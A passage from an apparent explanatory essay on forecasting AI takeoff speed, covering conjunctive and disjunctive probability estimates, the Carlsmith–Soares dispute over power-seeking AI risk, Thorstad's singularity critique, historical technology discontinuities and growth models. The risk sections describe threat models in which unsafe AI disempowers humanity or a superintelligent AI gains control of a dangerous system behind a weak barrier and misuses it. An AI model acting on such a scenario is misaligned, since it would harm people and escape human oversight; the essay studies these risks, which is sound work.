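She has already put the probability of a discontinuity at 30 per cent in worlds with an explosion and large changes beforehand. The total probability of an explosion with a discontinuity is therefore 40 per cent, with 28 points from worlds with little change beforehand and 12 from worlds with large changes. Suppose that takeoffs with both an explosion and a discontinuity always last less than a year, that a quarter of explosions without a discontinuity do too, and that takeoffs without an explosion never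 do.

| Kind of takeoff | Probability | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion with a discontinuity | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Explosion without a discontinuity | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| No explosion | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With these numbers, the two stories are equally likely, and so are the two classes. Hard takeoff looks two and a half times less likely only when Yudkowsky's story is compared with all soft takeoffs. The reverse mismatch, comparing all hard takeoffs with Christiano's exact scenario, makes hard takeoff look two and a half times more likely.

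### When multiplying goes wrong

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and so about a 2 per cent chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then gave him a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* reports that prediction markets gave him 75 per cent.

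Yudkowsky thought Silver had committed what he called the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone divides an outcome into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a tiny one. He thought Silver had probably still pictured Trump as a weak candidate in the last stages, when he should have pictured a candidate who had just won four times. Even people who know they should make this adjustment find it hard, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one. People also overlook ways around a step. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump collected enough delegates to avoid one.

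People's reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also lower the result. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give a combined probability of 35 per cent, while ten at 98 per cent give 82 per cent. Few people could say whether a particular step deserves 90 or 98, and many would think 98 sounded arrogant, yet the choice more than doubles the answer. A sceptic can lower it further by adding more steps.

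Later steps often deserve higher probabilities than earlier ones because the steps can share a cause. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI research responds very strongly to better AI. If it does, each of the four conditions for the classic hard takeoff has a 90 per cent chance. If it doesn't, each has a 33 per cent chance. Each condition alone then has a probability of about 50 per cent, as in the first calculation. But each one that comes true makes the shared cause more likely, so the probability of each condition, given the ones before it, rises from 50 to 64, 76 and 84 per cent. The probability that all four hold is about 21 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if they were independent.

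Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should estimate a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already took the earlier steps as given, and that he had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted more examples of where the method had or hadn't been useful before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in the discussion that the top forecasters routinely broke questions down this way. A ban therefore goes too far, since the multiplication is correct whenever the probabilities are properly conditional, and the errors Yudkowsky describes are in the probabilities people choose to multiply.

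### A dispute about risk

The most detailed argument over this method is about the risk from AI rather than the speed of takeoff. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, divided an AI catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities. According to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5 per cent, then raised it a year later to more than 10 per cent.

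Carlsmith's main argument has six steps. A shorter version has three: people become able to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals, safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones disempower humanity. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave these steps probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent.

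Soares suspected that much of Carlsmith's answer came from the form of the argument. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50 per cent, and multiplying the steps then gives about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two. When Soares made quick guesses for the six-step version himself, he got 69 per cent, eight points below his three-step answer. He took the gap as a sign that he too had made his later steps too uncertain.

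Carlsmith had also reversed his argument, so that humanity survives if any one step fails. Soares objected that this only moves the bias, because three 50 per cent chances of escape give a survival probability of 7/8. He suggested also listing the requirements for survival. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare (50 per cent), a fairly easy technical problem (75 per cent) and a careful research culture (60 per cent), which together have a probability of 22.5 per cent.

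Carlsmith answered that some claims really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities. Doing this well means dividing an argument where it naturally divides and giving any shared cause its own step. In Trump's case, that step would be whether he was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith also doubted that survival needs everything on Soares's list, since a careless research community might still solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving when at least one requirement fails, the overall probability of survival rises from 22.5 to 38 per cent.

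Soares, writing as So8res (2022), set out his side of the argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. "AGI" means artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. He thinks that disaster could happen in many ways and that survival has many requirements, and he puts the chance of ruin above 90 per cent. He admits that the requirements are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competently humanity behaves. Adding requirements therefore cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. One reader complained that he had left out other ways for things to go well, including a very slow takeoff.

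Carlsmith has the better general rule, but Soares is right that it matters whether the requirements are listed for catastrophe or for survival. Forecasters can check their estimates by making sure the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 100 per cent. Someone who accepted 5 per cent for catastrophe from one list and 22.5 per cent for survival from the other would leave 72.5 per cent unaccounted for. None of these figures is a probability of hard takeoff, because a takeoff can be fast and safe or slow and disastrous, although speed affects the risk.

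### Several routes to the same outcome

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Soares's colleagues at MIRI, makes a similar argument about speed. It holds that AI with human-level skill in science and engineering could quickly outperform people. It treats this claim as disjunctive, since any one of many possible advantages would be enough, such as thinking faster, being far better at mathematics or gaining ability from additional computing power.

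Suppose there are four independent routes to a hard takeoff, each with a probability of 10 per cent. The chance that all four fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Even if a critic shows that each of four routes to hard takeoff has only a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 34 per cent if the routes are independent. The earlier figure of 6 per cent also assumed independence. If the four routes are actually the same route described in four ways, the total is 10 per cent. If no two can occur together, it is 40 per cent. If all four need a common condition that has a 50 per cent chance, and each then has an independent 20 per cent chance, the total is about 30 per cent.

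A long list of routes to an outcome can mislead as easily as a long list of steps. If there are ten independent routes, the outcome has a 65 per cent chance when each route has a 10 per cent chance, but only 18 per cent when each has 2 per cent. Someone who is unwilling to go below 10 per cent for any route can therefore make almost any outcome look likely by listing more routes.

Most scenarios mix "and" with "or". Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, lists what would be enough for a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks:

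1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or it acquires that knowledge quickly.
3. It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something dangerous.
4. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
5. It misuses that ability quickly.

The "or" in the second item makes a large difference. If the AI has a 30 per cent chance of already knowing enough and, if it doesn't, a 20 per cent chance of learning it quickly, the condition has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 per cent. A forecaster who counted only fast learning would use 20 per cent and cut her final answer by more than half. Luuk thinks learning will be slow when it requires physical experiments, but that an AI could avoid the delay by taking a purely digital route or by using a dangerous system that already exists behind a weak barrier.

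Luuk says that disagreements about fast takeoff depend on which link people find implausible. This helps locate a disagreement, but multiplying the probabilities of the links doesn't give the probability of a hard takeoff. The last three links concern control and harm, and an AI could become far more capable than people within a week without any of them. The list also gives conditions that are sufficient for a fast catastrophe but doesn't show that each is necessary, so the product is only a minimum for that catastrophe's probability.

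### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad applies a similar analysis to the intelligence explosion. The singularity hypothesis that Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks has several parts. AI improves its own general intelligence, the growth accelerates, and it continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person and human history has changed fundamentally. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence. His doubts are about the growth, and he gives five reasons for them:

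- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means having a low prior probability.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest cannot, the program becomes only ten times faster.
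- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the supply of energy and the size of atoms.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also examines the two best-known philosophical arguments for the hypothesis. One is from David Chalmers, who holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, whose design abilities differed a little from the average person's and led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made, cannot show that returns will stay high through many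 rounds of self-improvement. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people cleverer than Turing could not have designed a computer.

Bostrom argues that AI will improve quickly because people, and later AI, will put a great deal of effort into a problem that responds easily to effort. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad found that many of Bostrom's examples plausibly described rapid improvement but gave no evidence that it would happen. Others, such as the suggestion that a single insight about software might be all that is missing, only restated the hypothesis.

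Thorstad's criticism of these two arguments is convincing, but refuting an argument for a claim mostly returns a forecaster to her prior. The refutation lowers her probability further only if she expected able defenders to have found a better argument by now. Thorstad may also be counting the same evidence twice when he sets a low prior, if the singularity seems extraordinary only because ideas get harder to find and growth hits limits.

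Thorstad is also criticizing a narrower claim than hard takeoff. AI that doubled in ability every month would go through a hard takeoff, but its growth rate would stay constant, while in most models of the singularity the rate keeps rising. Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, but that they become a problem over many orders of magnitude. His argument is therefore strongest against the most extreme scenarios and weaker against a takeoff that stops after a few large steps. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches much the same conclusion after reviewing the philosophers' criticism. It considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but still finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety.

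Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks has the same structure as MIRI's argument, because a single obstacle could prevent a hard takeoff just as a single advantage could produce one. Suppose there are four routes to a hard takeoff and four possible obstacles, all independent and each with a probability of 10 per cent, and any one obstacle blocks every route. Hard takeoff then requires at least one route and no obstacles, which has a probability of 0.34 × 0.66, or about 23 per cent. Both sides can truthfully call their own outcome disjunctive, so judging which outcome is more likely requires probability estimates for both the routes and the obstacles.

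### How to discount a detailed scenario

Suppose someone predicts that in 2031 an American company will discover a new training method, and that within three weeks its AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The forecaster who gave hard takeoff 50 per cent might break the story down like this:

| Detail | Probability, given the details above | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
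| Takeoff lasts less than a year | 50% | 50% |
| It lasts less than a month | 40% | 20% |
| A new training method sets it off | 50% | 10% |
| The company is American | 80% | 8% |
| It happens in 2031 | 10% | 0.8% |

1. Decide what the question is, and remove every detail that the question doesn't ask about. If it is whether takeoff will be hard, the answer is in the first row, and the 0.8 per cent is irrelevant.
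2. Estimate each remaining detail as if the ones above it had already happened. If one cause would make several of them true together, give that cause its own row.
3. Look for other routes to the same outcome and add their probabilities, subtracting any overlap. If the story has drawn attention to a route that the original estimate left out, raise the estimate for the whole class.
4. Divide the story differently and calculate again. The forecaster might estimate "an American company in 2031" in a single step, which should come to 8 per cent given the first three rows. If she finds herself saying 20, at least one of her estimates is wrong.
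5. Take a rival story with about as many details and treat it in the same way. A prediction that takeoff will begin in 2031 at three American companies and last exactly 12 years would probably also end up below 1 per cent, which is no more evidence against soft takeoff than the 0.8 per cent is against hard.

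## How often past technologies jumped ahead of trend

One condition in these scenarios, a discontinuity, has also occurred in other technologies, so forecasters can count how often it happened. The main count comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

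### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts follows Grace's definition and measures a jump in years of progress at the old rate. Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, make a simple case. Physicists have kept finding ones that work at warmer temperatures. The first was mercury, which in 1911 had to be cooled to 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, an average gain of 0.41 a year. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin. The old rate would have needed 141 years for that, and only one year had passed:

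(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the same figure. The method subtracts elapsed time, so a hundred years' worth of progress that arrives all at once after a hundred years without progress does not count as a jump (AI Impacts, 2019).

AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. When a trend is noisy and has few data points, a new record can be a century ahead of the best guess without being very surprising. Of the 39 large jumps AI Impacts found, only 14 were robust. Ten events caused all 14, since one event can affect several trends.

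| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
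| 1918 | Paris Gun | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

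Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, each trend had about one such jump per thousand years.

### The bomb and the chess program

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, an increase of about eleven more doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

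The price of explosive power did not jump in the same way. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds that nuclear and conventional bombs were comparable in cost during the war. But it estimates that by 1950, killing people with nuclear weapons was about ten times cheaper than with firebombing.

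Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by as much as ten years. The first is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. Grace found this progress so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stood out, while AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts a jump in 2007 at a little over five years. The second trend is in image recognition, where AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 contest and drew many researchers to deep learning, was less than ten years ahead. But the image-recognition trend is based on only two years of earlier contests, and two trends are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

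### Where jumps happen

Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships. Those 16 trends had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. People often build something extreme in one respect for reasons that have little to do with the general state of technology. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. The Germans wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians, and Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time.

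Companies are trying hard to improve AI's general ability, so this pattern is mild evidence against a jump in it. The evidence is only mild because the pattern could come from how people suggested trends to study.

Other jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then planes were far faster than ships. Missiles caused a similar jump over planes in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

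Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 discovery, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards.

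### Why the rate is an upper bound

AI Impacts' sample exaggerates how common jumps are, because the group went looking for them. It asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for them and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. This produced about ninety suggestions, and the group tried to study the ones most likely to contain a large jump. If trends with a jump were four times as likely to be studied as trends without one, a true share of 10 per cent would appear as 31 per cent in the sample, almost exactly what AI Impacts found.

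So AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. The bound is loose because the group studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

The yearly rate may not be an upper bound for a modern technology. Some of the trends run for thousands of years, and most of the jumps that AI Impacts found came after 1800, so the long earlier periods lower the average, even though the choice of trends raises it. AI Impacts also found a rate of only 0.02 per cent a year across all years of all the trends, but it warns that ancient periods with poor data heavily influence this number.

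### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate a prior for how often technologies jump ahead of trend. He took 50 technologies from a list of histories on Wikipedia, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities when they compiled it. The list includes aviation, condoms, furniture and roller coasters. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

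This method covers technologies without good data, but it depends on one person's judgement, and Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. Critics disputed several of the 12, including the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips. It was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the cost of computing kept falling at about the same rate after it appeared in 1959. Critics also disputed petroleum, where the jump seemed to be in how much people used. Use can rise abruptly when people switch fuels, even if heating a home gets no cheaper.

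Sempere guessed that a more thorough study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust. That would leave four technologies out of 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounded to about 10. A member of the AI Impacts team compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had counted seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. Applying that ratio to all 12 gives about five technologies, or 10 per cent. The two estimates are compatible, though Sempere noted that eight cases are very few.

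Sempere also estimated the yearly chance of a big jump. Measured from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1 per cent a year. But people dreamed of flying for millennia before anyone could build an aeroplane, so he then measured each wait from 1750 or from when the technology began, whichever was later. This meant dropping printing, whose jump came in 1450. The remaining 11 waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which implies a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year for a technology that jumps at some point.

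For AI, he raised the chance of a large, robust jump to 30 per cent and the yearly rate to 2 per cent. He said that he hadn't done this in a principled way and that more thought might change the numbers a lot. One reason he gave was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity, but this is weak support for tripling a prior. Others replied that OpenAI had noticed how performance improved with size and had simply built a larger model, which performed about as well as the trend predicted. GPT-3 did have ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the largest model of four months earlier, so its size may have been ahead of trend even if its performance wasn't.

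### The chance of a jump within ten years

To turn these figures into a forecast for a decade, multiply the chance that the technology ever jumps by the chance that the jump comes within the next ten years if it does:

P(jump within ten years) = share × (1 − (1 − yearly rate)¹⁰)

Sempere's adjusted figures for AI give 0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 5.5 per cent. AI Impacts' rate already averages over trends with and without jumps, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by the share of trends that jump. It gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent.

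| Source of the figures | Share that ever jump | Yearly rate | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' average | Already included | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Sempere, large and robust jumps | 10% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Sempere, all big jumps | 24% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Sempere, adjusted for AI | 30% | 2% | 5.5% |

The agreement between the first two rows is partly luck. AI Impacts picked likely candidates and followed some of them through very long histories, while Sempere used a broader list and covered mostly recent centuries.

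These numbers are far below the 40 per cent that the forecaster in the previous section gave to an explosion with a discontinuity. Moving from 5.5 per cent to 40 per cent requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11, and starting from 1 per cent requires a ratio of 66. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because her figure could include jumps of 20 or 30 years, which are more common than jumps of a century.

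The formula also assumes that a jump is equally likely in any year. A critic of Sempere's figure argued that the relevant jump for AI is one around the time it reaches human level, and that the chance of this could easily be 5 per cent or less even if 24 per cent of technologies jump at some point. He added that after 60 years of work on AI, researchers had probably found many of the easy improvements. On the other hand, Sempere noted that his rates might apply only while humans do the research.

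### Objections to counting jumps

Some critics think the exercise is meaningless because a determined researcher can always find some measure that changed smoothly. The price of explosive power barely moved in 1945, for example, but nuclear weapons still mattered to anyone planning a war. In AI Impacts' own data, the size of a jump depends heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards infinity at a fixed date.

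Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed jumps away. If he had, his 24 per cent would be too low. He counted radar as a big jump because progress was so fast, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each a little better than the last. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* defends the search for smooth measures because a measure that doesn't change abruptly is easier to forecast. This is a good defence when people can find the measure in advance, as they could with rockets, but a smooth curve discovered ten years later doesn't help a forecaster. Yudkowsky's doubts about smooth trends rest on the same point.

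One critic thought forecasters should look at physics instead of extrapolating past trends. Scientists in the early twentieth century could measure the masses of uranium and the atoms it splits into. Those masses, unlike a graph of conventional explosives, indicated how much energy a nuclear weapon could release. But physics offers no such simple measurement for AI, at least so far, so forecasters are left with the record of past technologies and arguments about whether it applies. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. *Continuity assumptions* lists the intuition that the world is continuous or discontinuous among the few main sources of disagreement about AI safety.

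A related objection is that surprise matters more than the shape of a graph. A few specialists may watch a number climb for years while everyone else is caught off guard. European ships grew steadily in size, for example, but that made little difference to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that radar, one of his examples, did affect decision-makers, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. The critics are right that surprise is a separate question, and it probably has a higher base rate than jumps ahead of trend, though neither study counted it. A technology's reputation is also an unreliable guide to whether it jumped ahead of trend. Penicillin is famous for transforming medicine, yet AI Impacts found no sudden departure from trend in American syphilis deaths, partly because earlier treatments had already improved a great deal.

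AI could also jump in any one of many abilities. A language model might be on trend at predicting text but far ahead at writing code. If ten important abilities each had an independent 1 per cent chance of jumping within a decade, the chance of at least one jump would be nearly 10 per cent. In practice many abilities improve together, so the chance would be lower. Sempere's figures already include some of this effect, because he asked whether a technology had jumped in any respect. A jump in, say, diagnosing cancer would also not start a takeoff by itself.

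The last objection is that some of the jumps, including the first atomic bombs, followed a sudden rise in spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. If AI budgets can't rise that suddenly, those cases are weaker evidence about AI. One participant in the discussion of Sempere's estimate calculated what such a rise would have done. In 2020 a large AI project cost about $100 million, and an American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. The computing power used in the largest projects was growing so fast at the time that this spending would have put AI slightly less than four years ahead of trend, which AI Impacts wouldn't have counted as a discontinuity.

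AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the US government may also have spent so much because it could see an enormous gain ahead. Physicists mostly came to believe nuclear weapons were feasible only from about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 per cent of a year's national output on them. A government that saw a similar gain in AI could spend as heavily, so steady budgets in the past are only a limited reassurance.

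### Jumps and hard takeoff

A hard takeoff doesn't require a jump ahead of trend, and AI Impacts accepts that even an intelligence explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity". The comparison with nuclear weapons often obscures this. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that people who use the analogy usually have in mind a nuclear pile, which quickly goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as fuel is added. The jump that put the power of explosives 7,000 years ahead of trend is a different event, which AI Impacts attributes to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction.

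Counting jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look small in a fast-moving field. If some measure of AI's ability grows tenfold every year, a discovery that suddenly multiplies it by 1,000 counts as only three years of progress. That is well under AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, but it could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A 100-year jump in the same field would have to multiply the measure by 10¹⁰⁰.

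The base rate therefore has only a small effect on the probability of a hard takeoff. Suppose a forecaster thinks a takeoff would be hard with 80 per cent probability if AI makes a large jump, and with 20 per cent probability if it doesn't. If a jump has a 1 per cent chance, her probability of a hard takeoff is:

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 21%

With a 5.5 per cent chance of a jump, her total probability of a hard takeoff is 23 per cent. Most of that comes from the 20 per cent she gave to a hard takeoff without a jump, and neither AI Impacts' count nor Sempere's provides an estimate of it.

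## What the history of world economic growth suggests

The world economy is a closer comparison than single technologies for a hard takeoff that happens without a jump ahead of trend, because its growth has sped up enormously since prehistoric times and forecasters can ask how abruptly that happened. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than in the foraging and farming eras, but leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or a new kind of growth took over. These two readings lead to different expectations about the next transition.

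### Three eras of steady growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three eras, each with its own constant growth rate, describe them well. His later article for general readers, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, gives rounded figures.

| Era | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings so far |
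|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | About 60 times | 10 |

If the next speed-up is as large as the last two, output will double every three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60). Hanson gives a shorter range, a week to a month, which fits his preferred model better because in that model the industrial era is still taking over and its eventual doubling time is 6.3 years. The projection depends heavily on the model. A simpler version that adds up four growth terms fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

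Hanson also found that each changeover took less time than the old economy had needed to double. The change to farming took a few thousand years, and the change to industry took a few hundred. On the same pattern, the next changeover would take less than 15 years. The change to farming was sharper than the change to industry, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. If the next changeover is as gradual as industry's, Hanson expects output to be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth.

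Hanson's gradual change to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test of whether a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling. On Hanson's figures, the extra growth from the new era rises a little more than fourfold each year. Starting from growth of 3 per cent a year, output would rise by only about 37 per cent in the four years before the first year in which it doubled. Yet the whole change would take about six years, which is soft when measured in calendar time.

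The model's record at prediction is mixed. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the four-term version predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and Hanson's preferred version predicts 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold. The model does worse at predicting when the next transition would occur. The preferred version would have put it in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did.

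### One accelerating curve

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers a theory in which growth accelerates without separate eras. A larger population produces more ideas, and each idea can benefit everybody because any number of people can use it at once. Better technology then feeds more people, who produce more ideas. The model predicts that for most of history the population's percentage growth rate was proportional to its size, and Kremer's tests supported this.

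Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied a more general version to world output since 10,000 BC:

growth rate = s × output^B

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Growth is steady if B is 0 and proportional to size if B is 1, as in Kremer's model. For any B above 0, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman put B at about 0.55.

He illustrates the mechanism with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four within a generation, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and technology gets twice as much out of each. The larger output then funds four times as much investment, which triples all four in the next generation and raises output ninefold, to 36.

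Roodman also added random shocks to the model, to represent events such as the Black Death. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) gives the same median. He thinks the infinity is a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limits on natural resources or the time new ideas take to spread. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population in a similar way, apparently as a joke, and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth has fallen by half since its peak in 1968.

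An accelerating curve of this kind implies a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. With B at 0.55, every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the one before. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019. The next eight doublings would take about 13, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 years, so output would double in three years well before it doubled in one. The curve would fail the test only if each doubling took less than a quarter as long as the last, which requires a B above 2.

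The curve doesn't fit the past two centuries well. Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to a given date and compared its prediction for the next date with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. The nineteenth century therefore looks more like a break than the model allows, and Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He adds that this wouldn't rule out an explosion, because another transition could follow within days of the one Hanson projects.

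*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains why growth stopped accelerating after about 1880. In the most plausible models, good ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs a growing population. Growth accelerates only if extra output leads to extra people, but in most of the world richer families now have fewer children. AI could restore this feedback between output and growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* finds that growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers very effectively, because the economy can then use its output to build more machines. It also argues that someone who distrusts every model should still give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up so much before.

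### Guesses about ancient populations

Both readings rely on the same weak data. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so economists estimate early output mainly from population. DeLong (1998) compiled the output series that Hanson used, and its population figures for most of the period since 10,000 BC go back to an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978.

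Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave populations for Burma back to 400 BC, though they had only a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards. They acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled the figures out of the sky."

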